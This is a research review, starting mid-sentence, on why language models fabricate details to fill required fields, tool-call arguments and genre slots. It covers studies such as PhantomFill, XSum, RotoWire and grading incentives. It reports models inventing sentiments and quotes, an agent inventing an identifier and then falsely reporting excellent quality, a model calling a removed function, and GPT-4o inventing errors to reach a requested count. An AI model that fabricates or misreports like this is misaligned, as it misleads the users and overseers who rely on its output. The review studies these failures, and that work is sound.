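- In JSON with required fields, it had to choose a sentiment from an enum with no such value, list a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quote.

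The test has two main measures. The coerced fabrication rate is the share of answers in the required-field format that give concrete values for unanswerable fields. The escape utilisation rate is one minus the fabrication rate in the escape format. A short program computes both, but the prose answers needed a language model as judge. A second judge from a different model family agreed with it 93% of the time.

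Nine of the models are open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and have between 0.8 and 26 billion parameters. The other four, GPT-5.5 and three Claude models, are commercial. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained a fabrication, starting with the models that fabricated least in prose. Each cell covers 40 trials, except those for Claude Opus in the JSON formats, which cover 53.

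| Model | Prose | JSON with escape | JSON with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
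| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. It fabricated once in 40 prose answers, never when it had an escape value, and every time when the fields were required. With required fields, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies that did not exist. Nine other models also fabricated every time when the fields were required.

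The three Claude models behaved differently. Haiku, the smallest, refused the required format in all 40 trials and returned prose explaining why it couldn't fill the fields honestly. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. Sonnet filled in the fields and fabricated 90% of the time, with or without an escape value. Software that expects JSON, however, will treat a prose refusal as a malfunction.

Usman also tested an instruction not to infer sentiment and to state plainly when there was no reaction data. In prose, under an earlier wording of the task, the instruction cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference for four of the six models tested, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it returned a record full of nulls, and Opus avoided fabrication with or without the instruction. This part of the study had only ten trials per model.

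The other inputs are 20 customer-support tickets, each with details such as its priority and the number of earlier contacts. Where the customer's message should be, the ticket says only that the call audio was not transcribed. GPT-5.5 again fabricated in none of the prose or escape answers and in all of the required-field ones, but the three fields had very different results:

| Required field | Type | GPT-5.5 answers with an invented value |
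|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | Enum | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | List | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Text | 0 of 20 |

The model entered "frustrated" for a high-priority ticket with three earlier contacts, but wrote "no quote available" in the quote field. These results contradict the claim in PhantomFill's abstract that GPT-5.5 quotes customers it never heard. A model can write a disclaimer in a text field, but not in an enum that lacks an option such as "unknown".

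None of the Claude models fabricated anything about the tickets in any format. Haiku and Sonnet declined in prose to fill in the required fields, and Opus returned a JSON record of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. When the transcript was present, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so general caution about tickets doesn't explain the refusals. Sonnet's fabrication rate fell from 90% when the subject was a crowd to zero when it was a single customer. Usman suggests that safety training may discourage inventing one person's words more than summing up a crowd, but also notes that a field for a verbatim quote makes the missing evidence much more obvious.

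### How much of the effect is the format?

GPT-5.5's fabrication rate is 98 percentage points higher with required fields than in prose. The difference is much smaller for most of the other models. Averaged over all 13 models, the rate is 75% in prose and 85% with required fields. Without GPT-5.5, the averages are 81% and 84%. Nine of the models fabricated in at least 82% of their prose answers, so required fields could not raise their rates by much.

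Required fields can't explain inventions in prose. The wording of the question is a more likely cause, because asking how people are reacting presupposes that the model can tell, just as the question about Steve Jobs's mentor presupposed a temple. The 39% prose rate under the earlier wording also suggests that phrasing matters, though it may come from a different set of models. The like count may also have contributed, since 12,400 likes make "positive" a defensible guess about how people received the post, though they don't justify the themes or the quotation.

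PhantomFill therefore breaks the rule that neither version of the prompt may ask for the missing item. It tests whether a format can stop a model from declining a direct question, so it can't show whether a model would add a detail nobody requested, which is the question in the news cases.

The required format also combines two changes, adding slots and removing any honest way to leave them empty. The escape format separates these changes by adding slots but allowing an escape value. GPT-5.5 fabricated no more in the escape format than in prose, so the lack of a permitted blank made the difference for that model, not the slots themselves. Adding slots with an escape value had no consistent effect on the two Gemma models, raising the smaller one's fabrication rate from 65% to 92% and lowering the larger one's from 88% to 60%.

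A news story is closer to the escape format, because readers may expect a quotation but no software rejects a story without one. PhantomFill's most striking result therefore applies to forms, and does little to explain why a model invents a fire chief in a story about a warehouse fire.

Usman ran a further test with constrained decoding on five of the open-weight models. Without an escape value, they fabricated in 98% to 100% of trials. The rules account for almost all of this, because a valid record had to contain a made-up sentiment. The version with an escape value is more informative. In 203 trials, the models never used that value for sentiment, themes or the representative reaction, the three fields that contained the fabrication. (Five models with 40 trials each would make 200, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.) They used it 12 times for the level of controversy, which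 still left a full answer in the other fields.

Usman's conclusion that the models notice the escape value but decline to use it where it matters goes beyond the data. Nine of the 12 uses came from Qwen2.5 and three from Llama 3.1. The other three models never used the escape value and may have ignored it. The five models had also abstained in only about 6% of their prose answers, so abstaining was rare in any format.

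In other conditions, small models can abstain under constrained decoding if they are given that option. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) gave three small Qwen3 models requests in English and Korean that none of ten available tools could handle. The decoder restricted the answer to the ten tool names and "None". In four of the six combinations of model and language, the models correctly abstained less often than when they wrote freely, by up to 29.5 percentage points, but they still chose "None" between 36% and 64% of the time. Lee's prompts for these requests included two worked examples with "None" as the answer, which probably helped the models abstain.

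Lee also found that answer length can hide the effect of format. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping the answer after one line lowered correct abstention by 20 points, and restricting the permitted answers then raised it by 19.5. A direct comparison of free and constrained answers would have shown almost no effect. PhantomFill doesn't separate length from format, because its prose answers have room for an explanation and its enums don't.

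When the input contains an answer, the format may matter much less. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) measured how much emotional storytelling shifted the decisions of eight models. The shift was −0.8% when the models answered in free text and −0.5% in JSON, and neither figure was distinguishable from zero.

PhantomFill is the work of one author and covers only two kinds of synthetic input, both in English. Its samples are small, so a model that invented no quotes in 20 tickets could still have a true rate of about 16%. Usman reached the commercial models through the vendors' coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that these would weaken the effect, but instructions for a coding tool could equally well push a model towards clean, machine-readable output. Newer versions of the commercial models have since been released, and nobody appears to have published an independent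 replication.

### Tool calls with a missing value

Research on tool calls partly tests this question. In a tool call, a model operates other software by writing a function's name and a value for each of its arguments, usually in JSON. If the user hasn't supplied a required value, that argument is an empty slot. Unlike a model in PhantomFill, a model making a tool call can usually ask the user for the missing value.

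*System 1 agents* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2026) tested nine open-weight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, on requests to medical imaging and biomedical software. A required value was missing from 174 requests. The worst combination of model and reasoning mode invented the value in 62.1% of them. Even the most accurate combination overall, Qwen3.5-27B without reasoning, invented it in 27.6%. When the models didn't invent a value, they mostly answered without calling a tool.

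These models could have avoided inventing a value, which PhantomFill's required format doesn't allow, but they often invented one anyway. However, Tzanis and Klontzas were comparing them with their own method, which picks values from a list of candidates and so can't make one up. The language models received only the user's request, and an instruction to ask about gaps might have helped them.

Other results vary widely by model. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026), six models faced 34 requests with a missing required argument. Two models each handled 91% of the requests correctly and another handled 50%, though some of the failures may be errors other than invention. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that agents were much better at spotting explicit conflicts in their instructions than at noticing missing information. When information was missing, they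 often hallucinated instead of declining. *When2Call* (2025) directly tests whether a model calls a tool, asks a follow-up question or admits that it can't help.

Anthropic described similar differences in 2025, when it told developers that Opus was much more likely to ask for a missing parameter, while Sonnet might infer a reasonable value. The July 2026 version of its *Define tools* included a similar warning about Haiku models. But in PhantomFill, Haiku was the model that refused every time. A model's caution about an empty field in one setting is evidently a poor predictor of what it will do in another.

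*Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes failures in two models. When a user said "fill up my car", the small model Qwen3-8B correctly asked how many litres. When the researchers removed the refuelling function and the user asked for fuel and an engine start, it skipped the fuel without comment and started the engine. Another model, xLAM-2-8b, placed a stock order through a function the researchers had removed, with every argument filled in correctly. It made similar calls in 92.3% of 78 audited failures. The format can't have prompted calls it had no place for, so habits from training must sometimes be enough to make a model invent.

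An invented tool-call argument can do more damage than a false sentence, because the error affects the data the model gets back. In *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026), an agent asked to find faults at a factory's bonding station made up a plausible identifier for the station. The database found no records under that name, and the agent reported that quality was excellent. In a later experiment, the model fabricated 43% of the identifiers across 72 tool calls. These weren't true empty slots, however, since the agent in the factory example invented an identifier even though it had access to the correct vocabulary.

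### Extraction when the document is silent

In data extraction, a model copies facts from a document into fields. This is a cleaner test than a tool call because the model can't ask anyone for missing facts, and many real documents lack the facts for some of the fields.

Two unrelated benchmarks, both called ExtractBench, let a model score well by leaving a field blank when it should. *ExtractBench* (February 2026) distinguishes omission, where the model misses a value that is in the document, from hallucination, where it supplies a value for a field that should be null. *ExtractBench* (July 2026) gives credit for a correct null and penalises an invented value in both precision (how much of the output is right) and recall (how much of the right answer the output contains).

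Other benchmarks don't test empty slots. The messages in *LLMStructBench* (2026) contain all the required information, and *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on answerable questions. Nearly all the output in the second benchmark fitted the schema, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values in text documents exactly right. In one error that no schema check would catch, a model wrote "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist". The source had content for that field and the model still added to it, so an empty slot is not necessary for invention either.

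A required field's name may also affect whether a model invents content to fill it. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) investigates whether models treat the wording of field names as instructions. If they do, a field called "representative_quote" is a request for a quote as well as a place to put one, and comparing formats will overstate the effect of the slot itself.

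### The same facts in different genres

All these studies involve data fields. The nearest thing to a test of genre comes from Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, who gave 12 models three facts about a person, such as a job, a hobby and something the person's cat had done. From the same facts, each model carried out six tasks. The study covered 150 fictional people. Another language model then judged 143,616 claims and labelled each as supported, a reasonable inference, a stereotype or a fabrication. The last two together made up the following share of the claims:

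| Task | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|
| Describe the person's apartment | 57.8% |
| Letter of recommendation | 48.2% |
| Main source of stress | 39.8% |
| Weekend itinerary | 38.7% |
| Dating profile | 28.5% |
| Birthday gift | 27.0% |

The rate more than doubled from one task to another, though the facts stayed the same. But the apartment task explicitly requires something the facts don't cover, so it has the same flaw as PhantomFill's question. The letter task is more interesting because the prompt was only for a letter, yet the models added that the person had shown "exceptional leadership" or mentored junior colleagues. Sun and colleagues attribute this to genre, because writers of recommendation letters have to claim achievements. They also note that 40.4% of the letters' claims were fabrications and only 7.8% were stereotypes.

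The dating profile doesn't fit this explanation well. Sun and colleagues include it among the genres that oblige a model to fabricate, and it has conventions, yet it had almost the lowest rate. Perhaps its slots are easier to fill with facts such as a hobby or a cat, while a letter of recommendation needs evidence from work, which the three facts usually didn't include. If so, the rate depends on how well a genre's slots match the available facts, as the template account predicts. However, the study didn't list those slots in advance, so this explanation is post hoc.

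It also did not fix the length of the answers. Longer answers tended to contain a larger share of unsupported claims, at least by the models' own audit (correlation 0.59). The rates are also shares of claims, so repeating known facts more often can lower a text's rate.

In the same study, when the models had to list everything they could infer about the person, with evidence for each item, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. Using a list instead of continuous prose may explain why this rate was lower than in the six writing tasks, but the request for evidence, which none of those tasks included, could account for the whole difference.

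For *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying how models memorise text, a model wrote up each fictional fact sheet as news articles, social media posts, encyclopedia entries and other genres. The prompt for news lists quotes from relevant people among the features to include. Without that instruction, the dataset would be a good basis for a genre experiment.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies the genre of news writing while keeping the facts and length fixed, and counts the invented details in each slot.

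### How to run the experiment

Such an experiment could start from about 100 reporter's notes on fires, accidents, council meetings and similar events. Each note should run to about 150 words, with enough detail on road closures, the weather and the engines' arrival for a model to write 100 words without adding anything. The Dock Street note, at 15 words, is too short and would force a model to pad. The places and people should be fictional, so that the model can't supply a true detail from memory.

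The experimenters then decide which slots to leave empty. *RefusalBench* (2025) removes information from a text in several ways, some of which leave a visible gap, such as replacing a price with "an undisclosed sum". That would be a mistake here because the phrase signals that a detail is missing and gives the model text to put in the slot. Leaving the detail out entirely is better, as in the benchmark's sentence about a company that "announced a strategic acquisition", which doesn't mention what the company acquired.

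Before anyone generates a draft, the experimenters should list the empty slots in each note and what would count as filling them. A writing task in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) includes a similar fact sheet with a list of forbidden claims, which the model must follow. In a genre experiment, only the scorers should see such a list, because a warning against inventing a cause would change the behaviour under test.

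Each model then writes up each note as a list of facts, a news brief and a full news story, always in 100 words. The prompts differ only in the name of the form. They don't mention quotations, causes or damage, and they don't include sample stories, which would probably contain all three. For a fire, the template account makes these predictions:

| Slot missing from the note | List | Brief | Full story |
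|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Not expected | Not expected | Expected |
| Cause | Not expected | Sometimes expected | Expected |
| Damage estimate | Not expected | Sometimes expected | Expected |
| Number of the hydrant | Not expected | Not expected | Not expected |

The hydrant is a control: firefighters may care which one the crew used, but no checklist for fire stories includes it. If full stories contain more invented quotations than lists do but no more invented hydrants, the template is the likely cause. If stories contain more of both, the word "story" may just make the model write more freely. If they contain more of neither, genre has little to do with the problem, at least at that length.

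Some notes should include a real quotation, to show whether the model uses quotations at all and whether it copies them correctly. A second round of 300-word reports, twice the length of the notes, would show how much more the model invents in each genre when it has to pad.

Scoring is harder than in PhantomFill because prose has no fields for a program to check. Scorers who can see that a draft is a full story may also search it more closely for invented quotes. To prevent this, the experimenters can split the drafts into single statements, shuffle them and have people check each one against the note and the list of empty slots. A language model could do most of the checking if people reviewed a sample of its work.

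The number of drafts needed depends on how common the inventions are. If 34% of stories and 4% of lists contained an invented quotation, as in the earlier made-up example, about 25 drafts of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The true rates could be far lower. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization* (2025), a manual review of 983 generated news articles found signs of factual hallucination in about 3%, mostly claims that the reviewers could neither confirm nor refute. Distinguishing a 3% rate from a 1% rate would require roughly 770 drafts in each form, and more if drafts from the same note tend to contain the same inventions.

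## How do models learn to fill slots that the source leaves empty?

A model learns to write reports from reports that people wrote, and those people usually knew more than the source shows. For example, a sports writer has the league's fixture list as well as the score table. If researchers later pair the finished story with the table alone, the story contains facts that the table lacks. Training on many such pairs gives the model repeated examples of reports that state facts missing from their source.

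This mismatch is called source-reference divergence. The reference is the human-written text that the model learns to imitate. *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example from E2E, a collection of restaurant descriptions based on short lists of facts. The writer added that the place "is reasonably priced", which was not in the list. In an example from *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024), the writer added that something was a "fun game". That paper attributes the divergence to the writers' background knowledge and to the task itself, since the data are compact and specific while the texts tend to be more general. Both papers describe divergence as common and hard to eliminate.

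If most writers add the same kind of fact at the same point in a report, a model can learn that a report needs one, even when the source doesn't supply it. A stray compliment about a game probably teaches it little. Three well-known datasets contain consistent additions.

### Summaries of BBC articles

The XSum dataset contains 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary. The summary is the article's introductory sentence, written by the journalist, and the rest of the article is the text to summarise. The introductory sentence gives much of the who, what, when and where, which the journalist need not repeat later. Removing it therefore unintentionally creates empty slots in the source text.

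Maynez and colleagues took 500 of the articles and collected five summaries of each, one by the journalist and four by models trained on XSum. Three annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries and marked any words the article did not support. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three annotators marked something.

| Writer | Misrepresents the article | Adds unsupported material | Either |
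|---|---|---|---|
| BBC journalist | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |

The models added unsupported material almost as often as the journalists did, but nearly all of the models' additions were false. The researchers presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them. Pretraining on a large body of other text made the models' additions more accurate but no less frequent. BertS2S, which had this pretraining before it was trained on XSum, made additions about as often as PtGen, which did not, but 6.6% of its additions were true, compared with 2.2% of PtGen's.

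Divergence can't explain the misrepresentations, because the models made more than twice as many as the journalists did. Maynez and colleagues attribute them to the models' poor understanding of the document.

The study counted unsupported words of any kind, so it doesn't show how many belonged in a particular slot. In the summary about the London mayoral election, the year 2016 filled a slot the article had left empty, but "Nigel" replaced the first name the article gave for Goldsmith, which was Zac.

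*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), a later paper on XSum, separated true from false among the individual names and other entities that a newer model, BART, added to its summaries, and used the distinction in training. A model trained this way can still add background, as the journalists did, as long as the background is true.

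### Reports on basketball games

*Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) introduced RotoWire, a collection of about 4,900 reports on NBA games. Professional writers produced the reports, which average 337 words, for fantasy basketball fans. Each report comes with tables of about 628 entries, such as a player's points or a team's rebounds. The tables describe the game that has just finished and don't list the next one.

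For comparison with their neural models, Wiseman and colleagues wrote a simple program that fills blanks in sentences adapted from the training reports. It closes with what they call a typical ending, which names each team's next opponent. The program had no fixture list, so every report it writes ends with the first team going home to play the Dallas Mavericks and the second going away to play the Bulls. This is a very pure case of template-driven fabrication, although people wrote it into the program themselves, and only as a research baseline.

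Both of the study's accuracy checks were likely to miss an invented fixture. The automatic check extracted statements that matched a type of entry in the tables, such as a player's points, and compared them with the data. By that measure, the blank-filling program was 99.3% accurate and the best neural model 71.8%, but these figures leave out sentences about the next fixture, which match no type of entry. The human raters counted the facts that the tables supported and those that they contradicted, but the tables neither support nor contradict an invented fixture.

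In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) had three people check every statement in 21 basketball stories, seven from each of three neural systems. The checkers could use any source, and they found 418 errors, about 20 per story. Of these, 184 were wrong numbers and 105 were wrong names, which included places and days of the week. Many of the wrong numbers were probably misreadings of data that the system did have.

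Thomson and Reiter give an example of a sentence about the next game, which has the Phoenix Suns playing away against the Boston Celtics when they were due to play the Sacramento Kings at home. They call the sentence "pure hallucination" because the system had no information about the next game. They would not have counted it as an error if it had turned out to be true, since they were measuring factuality and not faithfulness to the input data. They don't count errors about upcoming games separately, so an unknown number of the 418 errors come from filled slots. The few statements that the checkers could not verify mostly needed data from earlier games, which the systems also lacked. One example is a player's average for the season so far, which fills the background slot of a match report.

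RotoWire became a popular test, but according to *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding* (2020), few of the researchers who used it tried to make their systems stick to the data.

### Reports on chest X-rays

Radiologists usually compare a new scan with the patient's earlier one if they have it. Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022), in *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, searched 226,759 reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, for 18 words that suggest such a comparison. About 76% of the reports contained at least one, most often "change", "unchanged" or "prior". That figure overestimates real comparisons because it includes phrases such as "degenerative changes in the spine", which describes a disease.

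Systems trained on these reports are given only the current images, but they write comparisons too. In the paper's examples, one system reports that the outline of the heart is "stable" and another that the heart "remains mildly enlarged". A third system, CXR-RePaiR, copies its text from existing reports. It searches them for the text that best matches the new X-ray and returns a whole report or a few sentences. When it says that a heart may have grown, a radiologist probably wrote those words about another patient whose earlier scan was available. A system can therefore fill an empty slot without predicting any words, if the texts it draws on have that slot filled.

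Unlike the XSum and RotoWire studies described above, Ramesh and colleagues also changed the training data. They trained a program to delete references to earlier scans, which reduced the number of related keywords from 259,376 to 82,074. They then trained one version of an improved CXR-RePaiR on the original reports and another on the edited ones. They report that the second version made far fewer references to earlier scans and show examples, but they give no count.

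The second version's reports were also slightly closer to the test reports, with a best similarity score of 0.235 against 0.229. But a radiologist and two medical students had removed the comparisons from the test reports too, so the test favored a system that made no comparisons. This is still the most direct evidence from the three datasets that reference texts can cause a particular slot to be filled, because the X-rays stayed the same and the reports changed.

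Later work shows that these reports rely heavily on comparisons with earlier scans. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (2024) used GPT-4 to label each line of a report by how much it depended on an earlier scan. In some reports, every line of the findings or the impression depended entirely on one, so removing those lines left the section empty.

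### Why the best-fitting model invents

An idealised version of the basketball case shows why training on such pairs leads to invention. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 training reports name the home team's next opponent, 200 don't, and the tables never give it. Let *q* be the probability that the model's own report names one. Training searches for the maximum-likelihood model, the one that makes the training reports as probable as possible. For this one choice, the probability of all 1,000 reports is *q*⁸⁰⁰(1 − *q*)²⁰⁰, and its logarithm is

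800 ln *q* + 200 ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this curve is 800/*q* − 200/(1 − *q*), which is zero at *q* = 0.8, so the best-fitting model names an opponent 80% of the time. At that value the logarithm is about −500, compared with −693 for a model that names an opponent half the time. A model that never names one does worst, because it gives 800 of the real reports a probability of zero. The calculation does not include whether the tables support the sentence.

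The NBA has 30 teams, so each team has 29 possible opponents. If all are equally likely and the tables contain no clue, the best-fitting model gives each a probability of 1/29 and is right about 3.4% of the time. In 1,000 new reports, it would name 800 opponents and get about 28 right, while the writers it learned from got all 800 right.

The example also gives a value for Δ, the difference in invention rates between a genre that calls for a slot and one that doesn't. Suppose the training set also contained summaries of the same length in a genre that never mentions fixtures, and each text was labeled with its genre. The best-fitting model would name an opponent in 80% of the match reports and in none of the other texts, so Δ would be 0.8. Divergent training data are therefore enough, in principle, to produce template-driven fabrication.

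Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a more general result for base models, which have had no training beyond predicting text. It holds even if the training data contain no errors and include many honest admissions of ignorance:

error rate ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here |*E*| is the number of plausible wrong answers and |*V*| the number of valid ones. To define *m*, Kalai and colleagues turn the model into a classifier that labels an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. They test the classifier on an equal mix of real training answers and random wrong ones, and *m* is the share it mislabels. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between how often the model gives answers above that threshold and how often those answers appear in the training data.

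The next fixture has 28 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right opponent and silence. The model gives each opponent a probability of 0.8/29, or 0.028. This is below the cut-off of 1/28, or 0.036, so the judge rejects every opponent and accepts only silence. It misjudges the 80% of real answers that name the right opponent, which make up 40% of the mix. The model is silent as often as the writers were, so δ is zero and the error rate must be at least 0.80 − 0.07 = 0.73. The actual rate is 0.77.

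A model that never mentioned the next game would invent no fixtures, but its δ would be 0.8. It could avoid these errors only by writing very differently from the texts it learned from.

A model can learn some facts if they appear often in training, and the lower bound on its error rate is smaller for those facts. Under similar assumptions, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A team's next fixture is harder to predict than a birthday, because earlier reports don't reveal which fixture follows a new game, however many of them the model was trained on.

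### How real models depart from the ideal

The 80% figure assumes that training found the best fit and that new games resemble the old ones. It also assumes that nothing in the tables affects whether a writer mentions the next game. If writers leave it out after a playoff final, for example, the rate will vary from game to game and only the average will be 80%.

The figure also assumes that the program picks each continuation at random according to the model's probabilities. A program that always picks the most likely option would mention a fixture in every report, because a mention has an 80% probability. The 3.4% is a simplification too, because NBA teams play some opponents more often than others and a large model may have memorized part of an old fixture list.

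The XSum models made additions in 63% to 72% of their summaries, fairly close to the journalists' 73%, but they may not have added to the same articles or made the same kinds of additions. Models also invent details for reasons other than divergence between training sources and their target texts. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), Parikh and colleagues found that models still hallucinated when their training pairs had very little divergence. The survey lists other causes, including poor reading of the source, word-selection methods that favour variety, and reliance on remembered knowledge over the supplied text.

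All these results come from systems that learned to write one kind of report from matched pairs of sources and reports. A current assistant learns mostly from ordinary text, where the divergence between source and text may be even greater. A news story on the web appears without the reporter's notebook, so the training data includes the fire chief's quotation but not the interview it came from.

Assistants are then trained for other goals. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. We therefore have no reason to expect an assistant to invent at exactly the writers' rate. Training for faithfulness could lower the rate, and training on the preferences of people who like complete-looking reports could raise it. In Usman's PhantomFill, required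 fields made ten of the thirteen models invent every time. Differences in training may explain why the other three did not always invent.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Supervised fine-tuning can bring back a form of divergence, because the people who write the model's example answers may know things that it does not. The answers then contain details missing from the model's own knowledge, rather than from a source document.

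In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer factual questions without documents and varied the share of examples whose answers were new to it. The model learned new facts much more slowly than facts consistent with its existing knowledge. Its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly as it learned the new facts.

It is less clear what the model learns from such examples. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding by Kang and colleagues that is close to the idea of a slot. When a fine-tuned model is given a question it can't answer, it imitates the answers it saw in training to other questions it couldn't answer. If those answers all gave a confident name and date, the model will give a name and date. The paper also describes a study in which newly learned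 answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts, so some errors may come from the model repeating specific facts where they don't belong.

These experiments used only short questions, so they suggest how a model might learn to fill a slot without evidence, but not whether it would add a detail without being asked. A direct test would train one group of models on news stories whose quotations all appear in the notes supplied, and another on stories whose writers added quotations that were not in the notes.

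Training a model to reason at length before it answers may also make it less likely to leave a gap. *Padding to k* (2026) cites a finding from the AbstentionBench benchmark that such training lowered abstention by 24% on average. The paper itself shows that open-weight models pad a list of extracted items when a schema sets a minimum number, and that reasoning made the padding worse in two of three models.

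The same paper describes a related experiment that raised a stated count to two above the true number. Four GPT and Claude models increased the number of items they reported by 82% to 94% of that increase, and in one case GPT-4o invented errors to reach the total. The number reported by Gemini models barely changed. Since the task was the same, the difference between the models must come from how the companies built and trained them.

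### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep hallucinating after this training because of how they are tested. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they may end up choosing the ones that guess.

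A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose that a correct answer earns one point, abstaining earns zero and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is worthwhile when the expected score, *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*), is above zero. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. So a model should answer only when its confidence *p* is higher than the threshold *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is one point at a threshold of 50%, three at 75%, and nine at 90%. Ordinary grading sets *t* at zero, which makes any guess worthwhile.

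For the next basketball opponent, *p* is 1/29, so a penalty of 1/28 of a point would be enough to make guessing pointless. An invented quotation, however, has almost no chance of matching what the fire chief really said, so a grader who checked it would hardly ever award a point, with or without a penalty. If grading teaches models to invent quotations, it must be because the grader doesn't check them and gives higher scores to stories that have them.

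The tenth benchmark, WildBench, is closer to this situation. A language model grades the answers from 1 to 10, and Kalai and colleagues point out that the grading instructions may lead it to score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They did not measure how often that happens.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested the argument on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions. They had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also reduced correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

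Kalai and colleagues then told the models how they would score the answers. The models abstained more often as the reward for abstaining rose. But with penalties equivalent to three or nine points for an error, all four scored below the zero that a model would get by answering nothing. Knowing the rules wasn't enough because the models were too confident in their answers. Newer versions have since replaced all four.

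The experiment shows that a stated rule affects abstention, but it doesn't show that earlier grading caused the overconfidence. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) changed the reward during training. Moderate rewards for saying "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without severely lowering performance, particularly in larger models. This shows that rewards are a cause of guessing, at least on question-answering tasks. Neither paper tested reports, where a model can abstain by leaving out a sentence and a grader may not notice.

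### When the form of a sentence outweighs its meaning

A genre template is a pattern in the parts of a document, but models also learn much smaller patterns. A syntactic template, for example, is a sequence of parts of speech, such as adjective, noun, verb. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Shaib and colleagues looked for cases where a model had learned to associate a syntactic template with a subject area.

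Their tests keep the grammar of a training sentence and change the words. One training pattern begins "Common knowledge suggests that" and continues with a claim that one thing typically pairs with another. Some versions replace the words with synonyms and others with opposites, as in "Common ignorance suggests". The most extreme version is grammatical nonsense that begins "Common Jell-O orbits". A model that relies on meaning should respond differently to the opposites and the nonsense than to the original. If it responds the same way, the form of the sentence must have prompted the response.

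The paper reports associations of this kind, which makes it more plausible that the form of a news story could prompt a quotation when the notes contain none. This is still only an analogy, because a match report can name the next opponent in many grammatical patterns, and a sequence of parts of speech doesn't specify what facts a report needs. The tests also measure responses to odd prompts, whereas fabricated quotations usually follow ordinary ones.

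### Internal signals of missing knowledge

A model might invent a detail because it has no internal signal that the fact is missing, or because it has such a signal but it doesn't affect the output enough. Research on models' internal workings supports the second explanation, at least when models answer questions.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into many separate signals. In a base model, they found signals that indicate whether the model can recall facts about a named person or thing, such as an athlete or a film. Changing the same signals in the chat version affected whether it refused to answer. They suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

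Anthropic researchers described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. The model declined by default to answer questions about people, but signals for a familiar name suppressed the refusal. If the name was familiar but the model had learned little else about the person, it could then give an invented answer.

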